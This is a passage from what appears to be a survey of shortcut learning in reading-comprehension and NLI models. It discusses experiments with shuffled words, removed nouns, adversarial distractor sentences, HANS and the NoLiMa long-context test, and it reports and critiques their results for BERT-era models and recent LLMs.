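The first term rewards correct answers to normal examples. The second rewards high entropy H, meaning spread-out probabilities, on the reduced examples x̃, and λ balances the two. This training did not reduce accuracy on normal SQuAD questions. Reduced questions now averaged 5.0 words, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and people scored 51.6 F1 on the new fragments. Training instead on fragments made by deleting words at random did not have this effect.

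Answering from keywords is not always a fault. *How much should you ask?* (2018) found that question-answering models did not need grammar once they had the keywords, and concluded that the models recognise specific words without encoding what the user wants to ask. But people often type keywords into search engines, and a person who had read the passage could easily answer "spend Astor money on?". A confident answer to "did" is a real problem, because nobody could tell from that word alone what was being asked.

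### Training BERT on scrambled passages

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on examples that they thought would teach a person nothing useful. They shuffled or removed the words in the training passages, questions or both, then tested the model on normal examples. The table gives accuracy on RACE-H (the high-school part of RACE), MCScript (stories about everyday activities) and DREAM (dialogues from English exams).

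| Training data | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.7% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Passage shuffled | 56.6% | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Question shuffled | 62.5% | 86.7% | 50.5% |
| Both shuffled | 55.0% | 83.3% | 41.2% |
| No passage | 51.5% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| No question | 57.8% | 84.5% | 62.2% |
| Neither | 45.3% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

On RACE-H, training on shuffled passages preserved 80% of BERT's above-chance score. Training without passages preserved 67%, so much of what BERT learned from this dataset evidently concerned the questions and options. On DREAM, training on shuffled passages preserved only 46%.

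Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on shuffled passages but tested it on intact ones. Their experiment shows that BERT can learn these tasks from scrambled examples, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses word order when it answers. BERT had already learned from billions of words of normal text, and fine-tuning on shuffled passages need not have erased what it learned. Their conclusion that BERT does not need correct syntax to solve these tasks therefore goes too far.

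In their second, more telling experiment, they trained BERT normally and then added gibberish to the test examples without changing the correct answer. In one version, they joined the question and all the wrong options, shuffled the words and put the result at the end of the passage. They reshuffled whenever a wrong option survived intact. In one MCScript passage, the narrator wakes at 7:00. The question is when the narrator woke up, and the wrong option is 9:00 am. The added text was "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?"

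Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 34.5% on RACE-H and from 87.7% to 36.2% on MCScript, where guessing would give 50%. Another version of the test replaced each wrong option with a shuffled sentence from the passage, so the correct answer was the only readable option. On MCScript, BERT still chose the shuffled sentence about 85% of the time, for an accuracy of 14.5%.

Si and colleagues also built up one gibberish option a word at a time to see which words raised the probability BERT gave it. The question asked when some people brought a total of $38.25. When the word "number" was added to the option, its probability rose from 0.21 to 0.54, and by the last word it had reached 0.90. They did not test people on these examples, but few readers would probably choose such an option.

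### Taking away one kind of information at a time

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) examined which reading skills the questions in ten datasets require. For each of twelve skills, they designed an edit that removes the information the skill depends on. To test causal reasoning, for example, they deleted words such as "because". If BERT-large answered a question correctly both before and after the edit, they counted it as solvable without that skill. The last column of the table shows the average change relative to the original score.

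| What BERT received | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | RACE (accuracy) | Average change, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 91.5 | 68.8% | – |
| Logical words deleted | 91.0 | 67.7% | −1.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8% | −4.6% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 62.0% | −10.8% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 59.7% | −21.5% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 35.9 | 51.7% | −38.4% |
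| Function words only | 17.4 | 43.2% | −48.6% |
| Words replaced by codes | 61.2 | 26.1% | −52.6% |

Deleting pronouns or causal words lowered BERT's performance by less than 1% on average. Many of the deleted words may have been irrelevant to the question, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that BERT ignored such words where they mattered.

The most surprising result came when the team replaced every word in the question and passage with a code made of its part of speech and a number, so that "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became three numbered nouns. A word kept the same code throughout an example, but its code changed between examples. After retraining on this text, BERT could not know what any word meant, yet it reached 61.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1. It must have relied on repeated codes and parts of speech. On RACE, where the correct option often shares few words with the passage, it did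 no better than guessing.

The averages don't adjust for chance, so they make BERT look more robust than it was. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 81.9 normally and 52.4 with the words shuffled across the passage, but with the questions deleted it abstained every time and still scored 50.1. Shuffling therefore left only about 7% of its lead over always abstaining. On RACE, the same shuffling left 61% of the above-chance score, but removing the passage entirely still left 37%.

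The shuffling also preserved some word order. To keep each extractive answer in one piece, Sugawara and colleagues cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled those, so a passage for a question with a four-word answer kept runs of four words in order. When they also trained BERT on text shuffled this way, its score on SQuAD 1.1 with words shuffled across the passage rose from 35.9 to 68.0. Some of that gain could come from learning that answers start and end at segment boundaries.

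To see whether people could still answer, researchers took 20 questions each from SQuAD 1.1 and RACE that BERT had originally answered correctly, and looked for a reasonable basis for the answer in the damaged text.

| Damage | SQuAD 1.1: people | SQuAD 1.1: BERT | RACE: people | RACE: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |
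| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |

People and BERT did about equally well on the two milder kinds of damage, which suggests that the questions were easy. The 45-point gap between them on fully shuffled RACE passages is harder to dismiss, even with only 20 questions. On a question about what we can learn about a teacher named Chris Ulmer, BERT correctly chose the option that he praises his students one by one, although the words describing this were scattered throughout the passage.

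Sen and Saffari tested the five BERT-base models described earlier on passages in which they had shuffled the order of the sentences without changing the sentences themselves. F1 fell from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 33.3 to 32.4 on QuAC, but from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA, which has much longer passages. They took the small losses as a sign that many questions require no understanding of a paragraph's structure. That is a fair criticism of the questions but not of the model, because a reader who finds the answer in one intact sentence doesn't need the others in order.

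In their other experiment, they replaced the correct answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage. With 90% random answers, the SQuAD model still scored 32.1 F1 on answerable questions, down from 78.5 with the original answers. The Natural Questions model scored 19.4, and the other three scored 2.0 or less. Sen and Saffari found this suspicious and inferred that some questions are trivially easy.

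The model may simply have learned from the examples that were still correct. A tenth of SQuAD's answerable training questions is still more than 8,000 correct examples, and the random answers follow no competing pattern. The differences between datasets do suggest that SQuAD and Natural Questions are easier to learn, but they don't show that their questions can be answered by a shortcut.

### The dispute over word order

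At about the same time, several teams scrambled the test sentences of other language tasks. *Out of Order* (2020) and *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) both found that scrambling made little difference on much of GLUE, a popular collection of tasks that includes NLI and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The second paper also tried other destructive edits and concluded that the best models of the time had trouble telling valid text from invalid.

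Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied NLI in the most detail, in *UnNatural Language Inference*. They scrambled each test pair in 100 ways, leaving no word in its original place. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa judged that the premise entailed this hypothesis both when the two sentences were in normal order and when both were scrambled. The researchers saw the same tendency in older kinds of network and in Chinese.

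Their headline figure is that 98.7% of MNLI examples had at least one scrambled version that RoBERTa labelled correctly, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the normal text. This says very little, because a program that guessed at random among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries:

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1

The team therefore defined stricter measures, including the share of examples where more than a third of the scrambled versions get the correct label. They also found that the models' output probabilities were far from uniform, so the models were not guessing. Word order still had some effect. A model that ignored it would give every scrambled version the same label as the original, but these models sometimes got a scrambled version right after getting the original wrong.

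Some of the same researchers then pre-trained RoBERTa models on sentences with their words shuffled. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reported that, after ordinary fine-tuning, these models did almost as well on GLUE as one pre-trained on normal text. The paper attributed the success of masked language modeling largely to statistics about which words occur together, and very little to grammar.

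Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* and found that those trained on shuffled words had still learned something about word order. They trained a simple classifier to tell from two words' vectors which word came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the model trained on shuffled words and 50% for a model without position vectors.

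The shuffling method is part of the explanation. The earlier team shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed together and in order. This was enough to teach the model that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also often kept some neighbouring words together by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled after the split, a little information about order remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

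They also tried harder tasks. COPA involves choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, ReCoRD tests reading comprehension on news, and WinoGrande involves working out what an ambiguous word refers to. All the models in the table had ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled pre-training | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
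| GLUE, average loss | – | 3.3 points | 18.6 points |
| COPA | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

The reason for the bigger losses is clearest in WinoGrande-style sentences, such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit the rest of the sentence equally well, so only their order shows who was explaining. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from simple cues. The small losses on GLUE therefore show mainly that its tasks rarely require word order.

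### Is there a right answer to nonsense?

Entailment holds only between sentences that can be true or false. A scrambled sentence is neither, so, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the task is technically undefined for such text. They describe three ways a model might respond: it could treat the text as meaningless and always answer "neutral", fail to make sense of it and spread its answers evenly, or ignore the scrambling and repeat its original answers. Real models came closest to the third. None of these responses is wrong in the way a wrong answer to a normal question is, and the models had no option for "this is not a sentence".

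People can also make sense of somewhat scrambled text, though unlike the models, they do badly when the scrambling is thorough. In the RACE and SQuAD check, annotators could answer most questions when the words of each sentence were out of order. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people responded to scrambled sentences much as they did to normal ones, as long as related words stayed close together. When the scrambling moved those words far apart, the brain response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words.

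The correct response is clearer when a model can abstain, as on SQuAD 2.0, where the question "did" is unanswerable and a good system should say so. For NLI, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, added this option by training models to label scrambled text as invalid. This made BERT-based models much more sensitive to word order on a range of language and question-answering tasks. Evidently the models could detect scrambling, but ordinary training did not require them to. A model that rejects scrambled text might still mix up who did what in a normal sentence, so this training does not guarantee better reading.

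Word order does matter for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested RoBERTa-base on this task, shuffling the words cut its score from 58.8 to 1.7, where zero means no relation between the model's judgements and the original labels. A model that rejects scrambled sentences as ungrammatical should score close to zero.

If a model answers a question correctly from scrambled text, the question can be answered without word order, but the model may still use word order in normal text. Sugawara and colleagues add that a model's failure after an edit is also inconclusive, because another model might still have answered correctly without the deleted information.

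### Large language models and missing nouns

In 2021 and 2022, Talman, Chatzikyriakidis and two colleagues removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns or all verbs, from NLI and other GLUE tasks. Fine-tuned encoders kept much of their accuracy. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these tests with eight LLMs and asked whether any robustness came from shortcuts or from having memorised the benchmark. They measured it by retention,

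R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

where s_clean is the score on normal text, s_pert the score on damaged text and c the score expected by chance. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, got 87.8% right normally and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72

and RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance performance. The main comparison was with ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer cues in the wording. The table shows retention in percent. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

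| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | – | – |

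The models that answered directly had a retention of 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models, trained on the same data, had nearly the same retention on MNLI, although one has more than four times as many parameters. Adding five solved examples without nouns to the prompt did not help the OLMo models, but encoders recover some of the loss when they are trained on text without nouns. This training raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI without nouns from 72.8% to 77.7%.

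Raw accuracy would have been misleading for several LLMs because damaged text pushed their answers towards a single label. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI examples, up from 52%. To correct for this, the researchers took the model's score for each label, subtracted that label's average over all examples and picked the label with the highest result. If removing nouns raises the "neutral" score equally for every example, the subtraction cancels the rise and leaves the differences between examples. By this measure DeepSeek retained 49%, compared with 22% by raw accuracy. The necessary scores were not available for Mistral and Grok, so their figures may be too low.

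One of the older encoder results had a similar problem. A RoBERTa model trained without nouns scored 47.3% on a two-label task, which is exactly the share of one label in the test data, so it probably gave that label every time. Three new runs averaged 62.9%.

### Memorised, guessed or known?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the LLMs might have recognised its examples even without the nouns. To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first had Qwen fill in a missing word in benchmark examples, and it did about equally well on MNLI and ANLI. They then searched the training data published for an earlier OLMo version for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises and more than 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. If familiar text made models robust, they should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI.

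Next, they compared examples whose premises appeared in this data with examples whose premises did not. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions. The search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrases.

The evidence for shortcuts was stronger but varied across models. The researchers trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses alone and called an example easy if the classifier got it right. Without nouns, the larger OLMo model lost 7.5 points less on easy examples than on hard ones. With only nouns and verbs left, it lost more on the easy examples. This fits the shortcut explanation, because that edit deletes words such as "not" and "never", which often signal a contradiction in MNLI. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen showed the same pattern, but the other five LLMs did not show it consistently.

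MNLI and ANLI also differ in ways other than their cues, such as the source of their premises. To control for this, the researchers created 368 new examples. The premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, so no model had seen them. Two other LLMs wrote 168 hypotheses following MNLI's instructions and examples, and 148 following instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. The remaining 52 examples paired old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers labelled all the examples, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended ones.

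| Retention on new examples | MNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| No nouns (eight LLMs) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven LLMs) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every LLM kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style examples when the nouns were missing, and every LLM tested on nouns and verbs alone kept less. Memorisation cannot explain either result. The new examples may exaggerate the effect, since the hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. Most of the examples also had only one annotator, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without cues were longer, but it is difficult to explain the reversal by length alone.

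Models can also be robust to damaged text because they have already learned the relevant facts. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with passages of evidence, and its yes/no questions contain few useful cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged only the evidence and measured how well the models' scores separated "yes" questions from "no" questions. With no evidence at all, five LLMs kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premise, probably because they had already learned much of the biology. Relying on learned facts is as much of a problem as using a shortcut for anyone who wants answers based on the supplied text, even when the answers are right.

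Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning protects a model from shortcuts, because it comes from one model, tested on 400 examples per task and scored by raw accuracy. On the new examples, Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern as the other models, retaining 50% on those in the MNLI style and 42% on those without cues.

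All eight LLMs got 93–98% of the cue-free examples right when the text was intact. They could evidently draw these inferences without the usual cues, though the cues helped when other words were missing.

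## Do models find answers by matching words?

Shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't affect the word matcher from the bridge example, because the matcher only counts words. To detect a model that behaves this way, researchers need readable text whose meaning supports a different answer from the one word matching would pick.

A fuller version of the rule has three steps:

1. Take the expected type of answer from the question. "When" calls for a date and "who" for a person.
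2. Find the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question.
3. Return the span of the expected type in that part, or the nearest one to the shared words.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives an example of a question that looks harder than it is. The question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. One sentence of the passage mentions building activity in many palaces and churches, and a later one lists Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A reader has to connect the two sentences to know that the dates refer to building, but applying the rule only requires finding the date nearest to the church's name.

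### How far the rule goes

Weissenborn and his co-authors built a small neural model around this rule. For each span of up to ten words, with start s and end e, it adds two scores:

g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_context(s, e)

The type score compares the span and its immediate neighbours with the question word, or with the noun phrase after "what" or "which". The context score depends on how many of the words within 5, 10 and 20 places of the span also occur in the question. Part of this score gives more weight to words that are rare in the passage. If only identical words count as matches, the weight of a word is

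(its occurrences in the question) / (its occurrences in the passage)

A name that occurs once in the question and once in the passage has a weight of 1. If "church" occurs once in the question and four times in the passage, its weight is 0.25.

This model got 56.2 F1 on SQuAD's development set, five points more than the logistic regression from 2016, and 37.6 on NewsQA. The best systems at the time scored about 20 points higher. A second model, FastQA, also read the words in order and reached 77.1 F1 on the SQuAD test set, close to the best single models. An early version of FastQA scored 74.9 on the development set when the passage words that also occur in the question were marked, and 58.2 when they weren't. Some of that gain comes from the design, since the unmarked version had to process the passage before it had any information about the question.

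Weissenborn and colleagues then checked FastQA's answers by hand. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors, and they concluded that FastQA, and probably other models too, had mostly learned the rule. The errors are better evidence for this than the correct answers, because a careful reader's answers would often fit the rule too (the right date is usually near the question's words), but a careful reader would not make the mistakes the rule produces. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", a word next to "Buddhism" in the passage, instead of "Taoism".

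In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) estimated how often the rule could work in 12 datasets. For each question, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it and checked whether the answer was there. They tested BiDAF, a model that predates BERT, on the extractive datasets and a similar model on the multiple-choice ones. Scores in the table are F1, except for RACE, which uses accuracy.

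| Dataset | Sentences per passage | Answer in most similar sentence | Score if it is | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |
| RACE | 17.9 | 23.2% | 40.8 | 43.3 |

On SQuAD, picking the sentence most similar to the question finds the one with the answer for 76.3% of questions. A program that always did this would score close to zero on the other 23.7%, but BiDAF still got 66.4 F1 on them. Word overlap clearly helped BiDAF, but the model must have used other information too. On RACE, overlap did not help at all.

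Answer types alone were less helpful. BiDAF scored 25.0 F1 when given only the first two words of each SQuAD question, compared with 77.2 when given the full question. Most of the questions it answered correctly from the first two words alone were probably like one that asked when hackers got into Sony's e-mail system, where the passage contained only one date.

Sugawara and colleagues called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only its first two words and the answer lay outside the passage sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard, and BiDAF's F1 dropped to 45.2 on them, partly because the definition excludes questions that BiDAF had already answered from two words. The team also examined 30 easy and 30 hard SQuAD questions by hand. Among the valid ones, word matching was enough to answer 59% of the easy questions and 22% of the hard ones.

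### Adding a sentence with the right words

If a model matches words, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it should mislead the model. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added such sentences to SQuAD passages. One of their questions was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" They built the distractor in four steps:

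1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
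4. Pay crowdworkers to correct the grammar, and others to reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Jia and Liang added the distractor to the end of the passage. Several workers corrected each distractor, so it had up to five versions. In the main test, they tried every version on a model and kept the one that produced the model's worst answer. In a milder test, they picked one at random. They ran both tests on sixteen published models, all older than BERT, using 1,000 SQuAD questions. The table gives average F1.

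| Added sentence | Sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One version at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Worst of up to five versions | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The version with one random distractor allows the fairer comparison, because the other version counts each person's worst result from up to five attempts, which would lower their score even if the distractors had no effect. With one random distractor, the models lost 29 points and people lost three.

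The errors also look like the result of word matching. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were also more likely to stay correct when the original passage repeated a phrase from the question. For one version of BiDAF, the question and passage shared a sequence of four words in 41.5% of the cases where it stayed correct and 21.0% of those where it failed. We would expect this pattern if the models chose between the real sentence and the added one by their word overlap with the question.

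Word matching does not easily explain all of the fragility, though. In another test, a search program assembled ten words of gibberish from common English words and words in the question. The gibberish reduced the four models' average F1 to 6.7. When the program could use only the common words, F1 still fell to 46.1.

BERT, which was not among the sixteen models, showed a similar weakness when Si and colleagues added gibberish made from the question and the wrong options.

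### When shared words suggest entailment

In NLI, a model can match words in a simpler way, by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to check whether models do this. HANS tests three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before. The first is the basic rule, the second (subsequence) also requires the words to be adjacent in the premise, and the third (constituent) also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit. The table gives an example on which each rule fails, along with the accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI.

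| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Half of the 30,000 examples are entailed and half are not, so guessing would give 50%. BERT, which had scored 84% on MNLI, averaged about 55%. It answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailed examples right and most of the others wrong.

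McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, which let them rule out some other explanations. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described something unlikely. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical patterns.

BERT's accuracy was 0% both on passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis and on pairs where the hypothesis swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It was right half the time about clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless". A model with no access to word order got only 1% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, so word order had some influence on BERT.

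People find HANS fairly difficult too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even with the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions excluded. But their accuracy was almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they probably weren't following the same rule as the models. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

MNLI's training data gave BERT little evidence that the lexical-overlap rule was unreliable. In that data, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can classify those correctly with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears.

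After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in every category, without any loss on MNLI. However, BERT may just have learned the templates. When the added data included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, so it seems to have replaced one crude rule with another.

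### Learning where the answers are

A model can also exploit an answer's position in the passage. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with distractors at the end, and its F1 on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the beginning and changed the fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that putting every distractor last makes position informative, and that inserting distractors at random positions avoids this.

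Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, studied answer position alone. They fine-tuned BERT on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage, then tested it on the whole development set. It scored 37.5 F1, compared with 85.1 for a BERT model fine-tuned on a random sample of the same size. The following table groups the test questions by answer position.

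| Training data | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in first sentence only | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| All of SQuAD | 88.7 | 88.6 |

The first-sentence questions were themselves informative. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences in those training passages, BERT's overall F1 rose to 81.9. With the original order, BERT could succeed in training by looking only at the beginning of each passage, and it learned to do that.

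BERT did not learn this shortcut from ordinary SQuAD, as the second row shows, even though about a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence. Answer position therefore does not explain BERT's score on SQuAD, although it could be a serious problem in a dataset with more uneven answer positions.

### Is matching words a fault?

Words shared by the question and the passage are often legitimate evidence. Someone looking for the opening date of a tunnel will scan the page for "tunnel" and "opened" and will usually find the answer there. Word matching was enough to answer most of the easy questions in the hand-checked SQuAD set. It is a flaw only when a model relies on it even though the rest of the sentence rules the answer out.

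SQuAD makes matching unusually effective. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* that its crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph, which led to heavy overlap between the questions and the important sentences. By contrast, NewsQA's question writers saw only bullet-point summaries of the articles, and the questions in Natural Questions came from search engine users.

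Methods that do well on SQuAD also tend to do well on other question-answering datasets, which suggests that progress on SQuAD didn't come only from exploiting its wording. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 separately on each dataset, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.87 between SQuAD and NewsQA and 0.84 between SQuAD and Natural Questions. The artificial benchmarks they made ranked the methods the same way only when they tested something useful on the human-written ones, such as recognising paraphrases and lexical overlap. Matching words therefore seems to be a useful part of the task in general. But because Liu and colleagues retrained each method for each dataset, their results don't show that a model trained on SQuAD can do without SQuAD's lexical overlap.

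Another objection is that few users would write an adversarial sentence. One of Jia and Liang's distractors, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", would be out of place in an article about the Super Bowl. HANS is also artificial, and fewer than 0.1% of MNLI's training examples contradict the lexical-overlap rule. A score of 36.4 F1 or 4% accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model will fail in normal use.

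These scores do show how a model behaves when word overlap and meaning conflict, and such conflicts can occur without an adversary. FastQA made its errors on ordinary SQuAD passages, and the rule explained nearly two-thirds of the errors checked. Many real documents also put similar facts side by side, such as the building dates of two palaces and a church. A sentence about the wrong year or company can share almost every word with the question.

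### Long documents with no words in common

Modern LLMs can take in entire books, and a common test of this ability is to hide one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack. In the original version of this test, most of the question's words also occur in the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version where they do not. A typical needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer "Yuki", a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which requires one more step.

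The team measured overlap as the share of a question's words, and of its pairs of adjacent words, that also occur in the relevant text.

| Benchmark | Shared words | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, question answering | 96.6% | 54.5% |
| Original needle test | 90.5% | 78.9% |
| RULER, question answering | 80.9% | 43.7% |
| HELMET, multi-document | 68.9% | 30.4% |
| BABILong | 55.3% | 23.8% |
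| NoLiMa | 6.9% | 0.2% |

The figure for ∞Bench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the relevant text there was a whole long document, which will contain most common words. In the needle tests, the relevant text was only the needle.

The haystacks consisted of short extracts from ten books, and Modarressi and colleagues removed any sentence that could suggest a different answer. They tested 58 combinations of needle and question, with each needle at 26 positions in five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 tests at each length. Lengths are in tokens, and the base score combines each question's best results on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. These are some of the scores, in percent:

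| Model | Base score | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4 | 68.2 | 48.4 | – |

The first three were among the 13 models in the main experiment, 11 of which lost more than half of their base score at 32,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were added later. All five date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been replaced by newer models, so their scores don't describe the systems of late 2026. GPT-4.1 already scored ten points higher than GPT-4o at 32,000 tokens.

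Modarressi and colleagues tested how much the missing overlap mattered by restoring some of it. In one set of runs, they used the needle's key term in the question, replacing Dresden with the Semper Opera House. In another, they kept the original question but gave the model four names to choose from, the correct one and three from the haystack. They ran both tests on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
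|---|---|---|---|
| Names the needle's key term | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One step (Dresden) | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One step, four names given | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two steps (Saxony) | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two steps, four names given | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

The direct question is easier because it restores the overlap and doesn't require knowing where the opera house is. The multiple-choice version still requires that knowledge. It gives the model names to search for, but all four appear in the text, so the model can't answer just by finding a name. Having only four candidates also makes a guess more likely to be correct, which may explain part of the improvement.

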